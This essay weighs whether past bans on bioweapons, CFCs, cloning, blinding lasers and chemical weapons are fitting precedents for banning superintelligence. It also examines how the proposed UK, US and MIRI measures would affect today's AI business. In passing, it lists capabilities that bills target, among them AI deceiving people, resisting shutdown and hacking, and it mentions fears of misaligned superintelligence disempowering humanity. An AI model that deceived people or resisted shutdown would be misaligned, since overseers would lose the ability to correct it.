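# Banning a level of capability in a thriving industry and banning an unbuilt technology: which precedents fit a superintelligence ban?

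## What is the objection to citing past bans as precedents for banning superintelligence?

Superintelligence means artificial intelligence that greatly exceeds humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. It remains hypothetical, but some of the largest AI companies say they are trying to build it. A growing number of scientists, campaigners and legislators want governments to ban it, because they doubt that anyone could control such a system and fear that it could kill or permanently disempower humanity. They argue that a ban is possible by citing earlier bans on biological and chemical weapons, the spread of nuclear weapons, human cloning and ozone-depleting chemicals. Critics answer that most of those bans cost almost nobody any money, whereas a ban on superintelligence would limit how capable a rich and fast-growing industry could make its products.

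Writers define superintelligence differently. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues mean AI "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks", while *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) limits the comparison to virtually all economically relevant domains. Sanders and Casar set a much lower threshold in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the summary of their bill in the US Congress. Their definition includes systems that only match human performance across a broad range of tasks, as well as any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Most people in the field would call an AI that broadly matches humans artificial general intelligence, or AGI, and expect it to arrive before superintelligence. A ban with a lower threshold would come closer to covering products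 already on sale.

### The campaign and its precedents

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reported that the signatories included five Nobel laureates, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the former US national security adviser Susan Rice and the conservative commentator Steve Bannon. In a poll released alongside the statement, 30% of American adults thought that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and a further 34% would allow it only after confirmation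 that it was safe and controllable. The proposed prohibition is a moratorium, a suspension of an activity for a set time or until stated conditions are met, but its conditions are demanding enough that it could last for decades.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in California, has drafted a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt the training of more powerful general models. A capability threshold, a limit on what an AI system can do, would be hard to enforce because nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous. Scher and colleagues at MIRI therefore propose a compute threshold, a limit on the number of calculations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train a model. They would also restrict research, because algorithmic progress (better training methods) lets developers reach the same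 capability with less compute. They concede that the agreement "would impose costs on industry and financial markets" and that the political will for it does not yet exist.

ControlAI, a campaign group active in Britain, has concentrated on legislators. Its founder, Miotti (2026), counted more than 150 lawmakers in Britain and Canada who want binding limits, up to and including a ban, in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*. On 8 September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to prohibit the development, deployment and operation of superintelligent systems in the United Kingdom. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reported that more than 70 MPs and peers had asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back the bill, and that the government would not. Private members' bills like this one very rarely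 become law, according to Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled their American bill two weeks later. It would ban superintelligence outright and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

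All these groups cite historical precedents. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, an appeal launched at the UN General Assembly, cites the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1975, the Montreal Protocol of 1987 on ozone-depleting substances and the UN Declaration on Human Cloning of 2005. When the House of Lords debated superintelligence in January 2026, Lord Clement-Jones also offered the Montreal Protocol as a precedent (Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). Another speaker cited the Chemical Weapons Convention (Westminster Brief) and praised Mary Warnock's committee, which proposed a 14-day limit on research with human embryos, for setting a standard long before the science caught up. Sanders and Casar liken their penalties, up to 20 years in prison, to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

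These precedents differ in kind. The 14-day rule comes closest to a preemptive ban, a prohibition adopted before the technology is in use or on sale. The Biological Weapons Convention is a purpose-based ban, which forbids making or holding germs and toxins as weapons but allows medical and vaccine research. The Montreal Protocol is a phase-out, a scheduled reduction of a product to zero or near zero. Companies were already selling that product when diplomats signed the treaty.

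### The argument in steps

Spelled out, the objection runs like this.

1. The bans that advocates cite succeeded where the technology had no commercial base, meaning firms, investors, workers and customers who already earned from it or depended on it.
2. A superintelligence ban would bind an industry with a very large commercial base. It would fall hardest on the makers of frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time.
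3. People who stand to lose money from a ban are a large part of the reason why bans fail. They lobby, sue, move abroad and warn of lost jobs.
4. The success of the older bans is therefore weak evidence about this one, and cases in which governments restrained an activity that was already profitable would be better evidence.

Moratoria and phase-outs fit the fourth step if the activity was earning money when they began. Output caps, which limit how much of a product anyone may make, catch or sell in a period, also fit. Performance limits may be the closest match, because they let an industry operate but forbid products above a set speed, size, purity or power.

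Critics usually leave the third step unsaid, although the argument needs it. Germ weapons and AI models differ in countless ways, and a difference matters here only if it affects whether a ban succeeds. If lost profits seldom decide whether a ban succeeds, the contrast between the first two steps is true but irrelevant. Someone could accept all four steps and still think a superintelligence ban wise and achievable. They would only have to stop using the Biological Weapons Convention as evidence for it.

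A more familiar objection to a ban concerns rivalry between states. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* reports that most criticism of a moratorium is about feasibility, particularly each country's incentive to continue while the others stop. President Trump said in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". This worry would apply even if no company made money from AI, as it did to nuclear warheads, while the commercial objection would remain even if one country had all the AI companies. In practice, the two reinforce each other. A government that believes it is in a race has good reason to treat its AI companies as national champions, supporting them as a source of economic or strategic strength, and to side with them against a cap.

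The first step, as worded above, is too strong. Nearly every advocate cites the Montreal Protocol, which targeted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), and selling these coolants and propellants was a real business. Critics have to handle that case separately, usually by saying that the business was small or that its owners had other products to sell.

### An advocate's own list of differences

Scher (2025), who supports a ban on superintelligence, gave one of the fullest statements of the objection. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, an August 2025 talk presenting MIRI's treaty work, he cited the US–Soviet arms control agreements, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the biological and chemical weapons conventions and the Montreal Protocol, then went through how AI differs from them.

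He first pointed out that governments own and operate nuclear weapons, while private companies build AI. This difference supports the objection, because shareholders can fight a ban in ways that military units cannot. It also weakens the objection, because arms control required superpowers to restrain themselves, while a rule for companies needs only ordinary domestic law, at least inside each country. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, an online companion to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by two MIRI researchers, gives uranium as an example of such a rule. Private firms may not enrich it without government oversight, however useful the cheap energy would be.

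The next difference Scher raised was dual use. With nuclear technology, people can at least tell a bomb from a power station. Greater power makes an AI model both more useful and more dangerous, so a ban based on purpose would be hard to apply. He added that people do not yet see AI as dangerous in the way they see nerve gas.

Money is also part of the objection, because the perceived upside of AI could be very high and the industry is far larger than the one that the Montreal Protocol shut down. Scher put the CFC market at about $10 billion around the time of the protocol and Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, at $4 trillion. He guessed that the AI industry was larger by one and a half orders of magnitude, or roughly thirtyfold. His two figures are 400-fold apart, and they measure different things. The size of a market normally means a year's sales, whereas a company's stock market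 value reflects what investors expect from all its future profits. The AI industry is surely the larger of the two, but the ratio is unreliable.

Scher's last point supports a ban. A state with nuclear weapons gains an advantage over its opponents, but he argues that a state or company that builds a misaligned superintelligence, one that pursues goals its makers did not intend, would die along with everybody else. If that is true, nobody gains by cheating, whereas the CFC makers had no comparable reason to welcome their own phase-out. But this deters only people who believe it, and an executive who expects to keep control of the system does not. Scher himself compares AI development to driving towards a cliff edge in fog. A company can profit until it reaches the edge, so self-interest would make it stop early only if it took seriously that it cannot see where the edge is.

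Scher cited his precedents to rebut the idea that regulating AI development is simply crazy. He did not claim that they made a treaty likely, and he told his audience not to take them as proof that such a treaty is normal or easy. This is a sensible use of history, and the objection does little to weaken it, because one example of states renouncing a dangerous technology shows that states can do so. The objection matters more when an advocate infers from past bans that bans usually work, because that inference depends heavily on how closely those bans resemble a ban on superintelligence.

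A harsher version of the objection, from online debate about AI risk, is a challenge to name a technology that regulators banned or held back for long even though it made a lot of money and had no substitute offering at least 90% of its value with most of the harm removed. CFCs don't meet this test, because their makers had replacement chemicals to sell. MIRI's supporters could reply that existing AI would be the substitute, since the companion site says that ChatGPT and self-driving cars could stay and that medical AI could have exemptions. Nobody knows whether existing AI supplies anything like 90% of the value, and investors who have paid for much more capable systems would presumably say that it does not. If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?* grants that a ban is potentially a big deal to the AI industry but calls it a drop in the bucket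 for society.

### Choosing the comparison cases

People can make any proposal unprecedented by adding enough conditions to what counts as a precedent, or make it look hopeless or easy by choosing a loose enough category for comparison. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, asked in his book *The Coming Wave* whether humanity had ever said no to a technology like AI. He compared AI with general-purpose technologies such as printing, which spread through the whole economy and lead to further inventions. The Ottoman Empire went without a printing press until 1727 and then gave in, and Suleyman concluded that for such technologies "proliferation is the default".

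Harrison (2023), in *Efficacy of AI Activism*, thought electricity and the telephone were the wrong comparison for AI. They came from a few individual tinkerers, whereas a handful of multi-billion-dollar corporations build frontier AI amid a rivalry between the United States and China. The chance of restraining a technology depends on the forces driving its development, even if AI may well resemble electricity in its uses. Harrison also pointed out that a technology that eventually spreads can still be delayed for decades.

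He proposed choosing cases by two sets of questions. The first concerns the drivers of development: who is building the technology, what intellectual, strategic and commercial value it has, how much lobbying power the firms hold, and whether restraint would make ordinary citizens worse off. The second concerns the motives for restraint: whether people feared present harm or future harm, whether they thought it could be catastrophic, whether there had been a "warning shot" such as Hiroshima, and what benefits the public stood to lose.

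Harrison's geoengineering case fits a superintelligence ban well on motives but badly on drivers. Harvard University planned an experiment, SCoPEx, as a step towards spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere to cool the planet. Swedish environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents an Indigenous people, objected in an open letter, and the university's advisory committee put the test flight on hold about a month later. The fear of an uncertain catastrophe resembles the fear of superintelligence, but a university ran the project, and the one commercial venture Harrison found in the field had raised only $750,000. He concluded that protest has most leverage early in a technology's life and that the best time to protest against AI may have been the 2010s, which is close to conceding the objection.

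But Harrison also found cases with strong commercial incentives. He estimated that protests raised the probability of Europe's de facto moratorium on genetically modified crops by 30 to 50 percentage points, and that of Germany's nuclear power phase-out by 10 to 30. These estimates are rough, since he spent a few hours on each case, and he disclosed that he had taken part in AI protests.

The research group AI Impacts uses a different criterion in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which collects cases where someone could have expected substantial value from a technology but passed it up because of harms to others. Geoengineering is again among them, and AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* puts the value resisted at one to ten trillion dollars a year by mid-century. That is large enough for the online challenge, which asks for a lucrative technology, but it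 is a forecast. No firm was earning that money or had to lay off staff when the technology wasn't developed. The profits from superintelligence are equally hypothetical, but the companies pursuing it already exist.

Any such list probably also omits some cases. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), the researcher Matthijs Maas argued that people underestimate how often societies have held back from developing a technology, because an unbuilt technology leaves few traces. People remember failed arms control more easily than they remember that the United States gave up weather control programmes and nuclear-powered aircraft, that the Soviet Union cancelled an early internet, or that states abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they had undertaken or considered. When such a case does come to light, observers tend to assume that the technology would never have worked.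 Maas therefore treats his list as a low estimate.

Maas's argument works well against general pessimism but less well against the commercial objection, because the forgotten cases are mostly ones in which nobody was yet selling anything. When a profitable industry is shut down, historians can find the lawsuits, redundancies and angry shareholders that result. Maas himself lists "no intermediate profitable use cases" among the features that seem to have helped past restraint, and accepts that such features are absent or weaker for AI.

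The objection rests on factual claims, so arguing about categories will not settle it. The first claim is that the old bans covered technologies from which hardly anyone earned money, which needs checking because advocates' lists include CFCs. The second is that the new ban would affect the business AI companies run today. A rule that covered only systems nobody has built would be much more like the old bans. If critics are right on both counts, the objection's strength then depends on how well governments have done when they restrained something profitable. If their record is good, advocates will have better precedents than the ones they now cite.

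## Did the technologies banned in advance really have no commercial base?

Critics are right that almost nobody was earning money from Antarctic mining or human cloning when governments banned them. Their claim is weaker for other bans on advocates' lists. An American arms manufacturer won a contract to build blinding lasers weeks before diplomats outlawed them. The treaties against biological and chemical weapons cover substances that drug and chemical companies handle every day. These companies kept their business because the treaties outlawed uses that their customers were not paying for.

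### Antarctic mining

The negotiators of the 1959 Antarctic Treaty left minerals out because they thought the subject controversial and premature. Commercial interest grew in the 1970s, but companies were reluctant to invest without a legal regime (Herzog and Parson 2016, *Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology*). The treaty's members spent a decade negotiating one. In June 1988 they unanimously adopted a convention that would have allowed a mining project if they all agreed it would do no significant environmental harm.

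That convention never took effect. Environmental groups campaigned to make the continent a "world park", and in 1989 Australia and France announced that they would not ratify, which was enough to block it. In Madrid on 4 October 1991 the treaty's members adopted the *Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty* (1991), which forbids any activity relating to mineral resources other than scientific research. The ban has no time limit, according to the Australian Antarctic Program's *The Madrid Protocol*, although Herzog and Parson call it a fifty-year moratorium. The procedure for amending it changes in 2048. Until then, any change needs the unanimous agreement of the members with voting rights. They also cannot lift the ban unless binding rules on mining are in force, according to the explanatory notes to Britain's *Antarctic Act 2013*. The United States also insisted on an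 exit. If an amendment to permit mining fails to take effect within three years, any member may withdraw and start mining two years later.

No company had a mine or a workforce in Antarctica to lose to the mining ban. The ban removed the option of mining there, which the American executive branch wanted to keep even after Congress had barred US firms from using it. The ban has not yet faced serious commercial pressure, and Herzog and Parson suggest that a stricter moratorium would not last if someone found a really valuable deposit.

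### Human reproductive cloning

In February 1997 scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. The Council of Europe responded in January 1998 by opening for signature a treaty against cloning human beings. In 2001 Britain made it a crime to implant a cloned embryo in a woman, punishable by up to ten years in prison. The United States has never passed a federal ban, although several states have their own.

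France and Germany proposed a binding worldwide treaty against cloning babies in 2001. Hardly any government defended the practice, yet the talks failed because delegates could not agree about cloning embryos for stem cell research. The United States and Costa Rica were among those that wanted to forbid research cloning too, while Britain, which licensed it, did not. In March 2005 the UN General Assembly settled for a non-binding declaration that states should prohibit all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life". It passed by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions, and Britain voted against it. So governments failed to agree on the kind of cloning that scientists and some biotechnology companies wanted to do, although the dispute was more about the moral status of embryos than about money.

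The people who stood to lose from a ban on cloned babies were a few maverick fertility doctors and Clonaid, a company with ties to a small religious movement. Clonaid announced a cloned baby in December 2002 but never produced proof. Dolly was the only live birth from 277 attempts, so any doctor trying this with humans would have expected many miscarriages and probably some badly damaged children. Most infertile couples could also use IVF instead. Cloning animals remained legal in the United States, where companies sell cloned pets and livestock. The bans have held, but few people have had much reason to break them.

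### Blinding lasers

Blinding lasers did have manufacturers. By September 1995 the United States had prototypes of at least five laser weapons and, by some estimates, had spent more than $400 million on research and testing, according to Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995). The army had sent two of the models to the Gulf War, though nobody fired them. That spring the Chinese arms company Norinco had exhibited a "laser disturber" at a trade fair in the Philippines, with a leaflet that listed injuring an enemy's eyes as a major application. On 31 August the Pentagon approved a $16.8 million contract with Lockheed Sanders for fifty prototypes of a rifle-mounted laser that could burn out a retina from 3,000 feet. The industry expected the programme to be worth $250 million in all, according to Arkin's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* (1995).

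The contract lasted about five weeks. William Perry, the US defence secretary, reversed American policy on 1 September, and on 5 October the Pentagon ordered the army to stop the programme. A conference in Vienna adopted the ban eight days later. *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996) reports signs that Norinco had taken its laser off the market. Doswald-Beck, a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross, which had campaigned for the ban, called it the first time since 1868 that a weapon had been prohibited before its use on the battlefield.

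The United Nations' *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) forbids states to use or transfer lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, even if blinding is only one of their combat functions. Armies already relied on other lasers to measure distances and mark targets, and the American and British delegations made sure these stayed legal, even if they blinded someone by accident. An exemption also covers lasers aimed at optical equipment. The protocol doesn't forbid production. Ten states wanted it to, but four objected that this would require verification, and the chairman agreed that inspections would have to be intrusive.

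A signed contract and several hundred million dollars of past spending therefore did not save the weapon, which counts against the commercial objection. But the buyer didn't much want it. Jan Lodal, a senior Pentagon official, told Arkin that blinding made many people uncomfortable and that there were "no ascertainable military requirements" for it. Human Rights Watch interviewed people who worked on the programmes and also judged that the weapons had very limited military use. The contractor lost one small programme, and the armed forces kept buying other kinds of lasers.

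Military demand for laser weapons has since tested the limits of the ban. In 2003 a laser lit up two Apache helicopters near the border between North and South Korea. Intelligence officials suspected a Norinco weapon that North Korea had bought, according to The National Interest's *China's Laser Guns*. In December 2015 the Chinese military's official newspaper reported that the country had been updating its "home-made blinding laser weapons", according to Futurism's *Chinese Military's Blinding Laser Weapons Violate International Agreement*. Armies also want dazzlers, which are lasers meant to blind people only temporarily, and have kept them. Neither the Chinese nor the American military thinks that the protocol covers dazzlers, but Doswald-Beck pointed out that any laser that dazzles at one distance will blind permanently at a shorter one.

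### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in 1975. It allows states to hold microbes and toxins only in types and quantities that have a peaceful or protective justification. It was not strictly a preemptive ban, because the United States had an arsenal until President Nixon renounced it in 1969. But governments owned the weapons, and no company lost a product.

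The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention but still wanted the weapons, and it secretly built a much larger programme, partly inside Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian organisation. Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992. The convention had no inspectors who might have caught the violation, and its members tried to negotiate a verification protocol from 1995 to 2001.

Commercial interests mattered in the talks on a biological weapons protocol. On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that the United States could not support the draft, even with changes. In the *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001) he argued that inspections would be unlikely to find a violator and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. An inspector could learn a plant's capacity, and so the size of its market,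 or see an equipment layout that gave the company an advantage. Rivals could also damage a firm with false accusations, which it could refute only by revealing more confidential information.

The American drug makers' association had raised similar points, including the risk of losing trade secrets and of unwarranted damage to companies' reputations, according to *Industry's Role, Concerns and Interests*. It nevertheless accepted annual declarations and investigations of suspect sites. Mahley told reporters that it was "incorrect" to attribute the decision to lobbying by drug companies (*Mahley News Conference on Biological Weapons Protocol*, 2001). An official would be expected to deny this even if it were true, but the Pentagon and the CIA had their own reason to object, since inspectors might have exposed secret research on defences against germ weapons. Ward (2004) argued in *The BWC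 Protocol* that the talks would have failed even without the American withdrawal, because some states had wanted all along to weaken the convention. Concern for commercial secrecy contributed to the protocol's failure but was probably not decisive.

### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the strongest evidence against the view that bans work only where there is no industry. States signed it in 1993, long after armies had used poison gas on a large scale, and it took effect in 1997. Its members have declared stockpiles of 72,304 tonnes, according to WFUNA.

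The *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), a briefing for student delegates from the World Federation of United Nations Associations (WFUNA), explains that any chemical intended as a weapon counts as one, whether or not the Chemical Weapons Convention lists it. The same chemical is legal if its owner intends it for industry, farming, medicine or another permitted purpose, and holds types and quantities that fit that purpose. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. The quantity test guards against people who lie about their intentions, according to *Fundamental Provisions*, published by India's national authority for the treaty (NACWC). A plastics manufacturer may therefore own tonnes of phosgene, which killed thousands of soldiers in the First World War.

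Three lists, called schedules, tell inspectors where to look.

- **Schedule 1** covers sarin, mustard gas and other substances with almost no civilian use. A state may hold no more than one tonne of them in total, for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes.
- **Schedule 2** covers chemicals with modest commercial uses, such as thiodiglycol, an ingredient of both inks and mustard gas. For most of them, a plant must declare its activity above one tonne a year and becomes liable to inspection above ten.
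- **Schedule 3** covers bulk industrial chemicals such as phosgene. Plants declare production above 30 tonnes a year, and inspectors may visit those that make more than 200.

The tonnages in Schedules 2 and 3 trigger declarations and inspections, but a company may exceed them by any amount. The only real cap applies to substances that hardly anyone buys.

The large American chemical companies lobbied for the Chemical Weapons Convention. Fred Webber, the president of their association, told the Senate that the association had helped write the inspection rules and had tested them in working plants, according to *Industry, business support CWC*. The companies also stood to lose sales if the United States stayed out, because the convention restricts trade in listed chemicals with countries that haven't joined. The association estimated that $600 million a year in sales was at risk, according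 to the White House's *Industry strongly supports CWC*. That was about 1% of the industry's $60 billion in exports, but accepting inspections cost the big firms less. Some owners of smaller businesses complained to the Senate about the burden.

Here too, the violators have been governments. The treaty's investigators concluded that Syria's air force kept using sarin and chlorine after the country joined in 2013.

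### Purpose and degree

Customers who bought ink, vaccines or laser range-finders before these treaties could still buy them afterwards. The treaties prohibit certain purposes, and almost no civilian customer was paying for those, so a ban could leave a large industry intact. The critics' premise needs rewording, because the industries often existed but the bans did not affect what they sold.

A purpose-based rule for AI could forbid anyone to use a model to design a pathogen, and AI companies would lose very little revenue. But such a rule wouldn't prevent superintelligence, and campaigners think a superintelligence built to cure cancer would be as dangerous as one built for war.

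AI companies sell general ability, and customers pay more for a model that reasons better or completes longer tasks. Superintelligence would be much more of the same quality, so proposals to ban it have to limit the degree of capability. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, developers would need approval and monitoring to train a model with more than 10^22 FLOP, which works much like the tonnage thresholds for chemicals. Above 10^24 FLOP, the draft forbids training altogether, whatever the model is for. A large quantity of a chemical matters to inspectors mainly as evidence of its owner's intent, while a large quantity of compute indicates how capable the model will be. Limits on uranium enrichment are closer to this sort of rule than any of the weapons treaties are.

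Advocates could answer that too much of the quality that makes a product useful can make it worthless. In the 1950s the British company ICI sold a pesticide called amiton, then withdrew it because it was too poisonous to people. Military chemists developed the same family of compounds into the nerve agent VX. Pesticide makers were, in a sense, selling toxicity, but the ban on VX cost them nothing because no farmer wanted a spray that killed the person using it. If superintelligence is uncontrollable, it too is worthless as a product, and companies would lose nothing by giving it up.

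This is probably the advocates' best reply, but AI companies can't test how dangerous a model is the way ICI could test how poisonous amiton was and then stop selling it. Scher compared this problem to driving in fog. Without such a test, customers and investors see each more capable model as a better product and a ban as a real loss.

### How much does an untested ban prove?

Governments find it easiest to ban what they don't want, so a list of successful early bans will be full of technologies with weak demand. Suppose, for illustration, that there was a 95% chance nobody would have mined Antarctica by now without a ban, and a 100% chance with a ban strong enough to withstand real demand. The absence of mines should then raise the odds that the ban is strong by only about 5% (100/95). The same reasoning applies to the absence of cloned babies.

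Blinding lasers are somewhat better evidence because two manufacturers were ready to deliver them, though the Pentagon's indifference weakens that evidence. Of the treaties considered here, only those on biological and chemical weapons have faced determined demand for what they ban. Most states have complied, but the Soviet Union and Syria cheated. We can learn something from that record about whether governments keep their promises, but very little about whether companies would obey a limit on their main product.

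Weak demand can also be a result of the ban. Mining companies held back from Antarctica because they had no legal regime to protect an investment, and the Madrid Protocol ensured they would not get one. Without investment there were no exploration crews, no proven deposits and no lobby. It is therefore hard to tell from low commercial interest today whether the ban was unnecessary or effective.

The same history can also be read as a lesson to act before interests form. The 1988 Antarctic convention came close to taking effect. If it had, companies might have spent the 1990s exploring, and a later campaign for a world park would have had to take something away from them. The Biological Weapons Convention took effect just as the potential of genetic engineering was becoming apparent, as Rosenberg observed in *U.S. Stalls BWC Protocol Negotiations*, so its negotiators faced no biotechnology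 industry. By the time governments tried to add inspections, Mahley put the number of relevant American sites in the thousands or tens of thousands, and their owners had secrets to protect.

The chemical industry complicates that lesson. It was older and larger than biotechnology, and it helped to write its own inspection rules. Part of Mahley's explanation was that the ingredients of chemical weapons come from a limited number of plants with recognisable equipment, whereas almost any sizeable biology laboratory could switch to weapons work. AI looks more like chemistry in this respect, at least for now. Scher and colleagues consider verification practical because training a frontier model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips. But an established industry can tolerate inspectors who are looking for something it doesn't sell, while inspectors enforcing a cap on AI would be looking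 for a better version of what AI companies already sell.

Acting early also has a drawback, because governments have little reason to fund enforcement of a ban when nobody loses much from it. The cloning declaration is not binding, and neither the laser protocol nor the Biological Weapons Convention provides for inspections. The chemical weapons treaty, which covered existing stockpiles and working factories, has by far the strongest verification of the weapons bans. A superintelligence ban would need inspections at least as thorough. The AI industry already exists, but governments could still agree on inspections before anyone has a superintelligence to sell.

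## Would a ban fall on today's AI business or only on systems not yet built?

The laws and treaties that advocates of a ban have drafted would only partly spare today's AI business, although advocates often reply that a ban would leave existing products alone because nobody has built a superintelligence. MIRI's draft treaty and the British bill would let people go on using ChatGPT and similar services, but both also restrict steps that lead towards superintelligence. AI companies take many of those steps every day when they train bigger models, improve training methods and hand research tasks to AI. The American bill could outlaw models already on sale.

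### Which systems count as superintelligent?

The parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg helped ControlAI write the British bill, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The group published its draft before Alex Sobel introduced the bill in Parliament, so details may have changed since. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines a superintelligent system as one that could seriously harm national security because it can neutralise, circumvent or subvert the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The definition does not compare the system with human intelligence. Scher and colleagues use a similar test in MIRI's treaty, which covers any AI with enough superhuman ability to "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity".

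Both are outcome definitions, which identify a system by what it could bring about. Hardly anyone thinks a product now on sale could defeat the British army. If the bans used only these definitions, they would cost the industry nothing today.

The American bill sets a different test. A press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, describes the target as "machines humans cannot control". But under the summary Sanders and Casar released, even a controllable system would count if it could "match or exceed" people across a broad range of domains or tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to do so.

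Some current models may already meet that test. On 3 September 2026, the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released its Astra model. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). If Brockman was right that Astra broadly matches people, the bill would ban a product that OpenAI has already released. OpenAI could argue that Astra falls outside the ban, though, because the summary does not specify whether a model must match an average adult or a specialist, or how many domains make a broad range.

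The sponsors may also have raised the capability threshold. When they unveiled the bill on 23 September, Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that it covered systems that exceed human cognitive ability, and Roll Call described it similarly. That wording would exclude a model that only matches human ability, but the difference matters less because the bill also bans systems that fall well short of superintelligence.

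### Banning the precursors

The American bill lists six "precursor" characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a hostile opinion article that quotes the text. The bill would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that shows any one of them, even if the system is kept for internal use. The characteristics include a system's ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, hack into computers, deceive people, help design weapons of mass destruction and modify its own functions.

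The bill's sponsors said when they announced it that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get round restrictions to hack into computers. Reason concludes that, by the sponsors' own account, the bill would outlaw models that the leading companies have already built. That conclusion holds if the sponsors described the models accurately.

There is some evidence that AI models were already accelerating AI research. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. Reason accepts that people could argue over whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but a model that automates research would qualify however much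 it speeds research up.

The ban on possession would also affect customers. A bank that downloads an open model and runs it on its own computers presumably possesses it, and would have to give it up if the model showed any of the six characteristics.

Casar doesn't seem to intend anything so drastic. Roll Call reported that he said the bill would not pause all AI systems and spoke hopefully about medical breakthroughs. The sponsors may expect companies to remove the dangerous abilities and keep selling their systems. In their summary, Sanders and Casar have the new federal department supervise the removal of capabilities such as resisting shutdown or carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks. A company might be able to remove a few narrow abilities, but it would have much more trouble removing the ability to do AI research, because a model that writes software for paying customers can also write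 the software that trains models.

The bill's pause on advanced development would temporarily stop even a company whose current models showed none of the six characteristics from working on its next model. After the pause, companies would have to submit their plans before developing a system and get approval before releasing it.

In November 2026 Casar suggested a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. He thought it might attract some Republicans. A rule that narrow could leave current products alone, but it would still interfere with how companies do research now.

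The British draft treats precursors more cautiously. It lists four "precursor skills":

- breaking into computer systems
- manipulating people into harmful acts
- acquiring money and other financial resources
- developing weapons or other high-risk technology

An AI system has one of these precursor skills only if it can exercise it without meaningful human direction. A company may own or sell a system that has all four, but anyone who sets out to make such skills materially better commits an offence. So does anyone who recklessly disregards the risk of helping to bring about superintelligence. A court would presume that the risk was substantial if the work had materially improved a precursor skill, but prosecutors would still have to show that the developer gave the risk too little thought or went ahead when a reasonable person would have stopped.

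Most new frontier models would probably trigger that presumption. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Britain's AI minister, Narayan (2026), told Parliament that, since late 2024, the cyber tasks that frontier models could handle reliably had been doubling in length about every five months. The newest models had improved even faster. Even at the five-month rate, a model released a year after its predecessor could complete tasks about five times as long. Under the draft, an improvement is material if an expert would see a "meaningful increase" in the skill, and a fivefold increase would surely qualify.

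A company can unintentionally train a model that is able to hack, because the skill of finding bugs in code can be used to repair a program or to attack it. ControlAI's draft addresses this by requiring ministers to write rules for managing abilities that are not precursor skills themselves but are likely to produce "transferable gains" in them. General programming ability is the obvious example, and it is one of the main things that AI companies sell.

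The money skill could also cover ordinary products. An AI agent seems to fit the description if it runs an online shop almost unsupervised and earns enough to pay for services or staff. Companies could keep selling such agents, but making them better at business would be legally risky.

The British draft also creates a separate offence of pursuing automated AI research. It applies when an AI system does a substantial part of the work with "material autonomy", meaning that the system influences the aims or methods of the research and no human has approved them before each material stage. The work can include choosing research questions, designing and training models, generating training data and designing AI chips. The maximum penalty for an individual is life imprisonment. A company could be liable for £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

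METR's estimate suggests that AI already does a good deal of this work at Anthropic. A company could probably comply with the British law by having an engineer approve the plan before each stage. The delay would depend on what counts as a stage. Approving one plan a week would be a nuisance, but approving every experiment an AI ran overnight would remove most of the benefit of automation.

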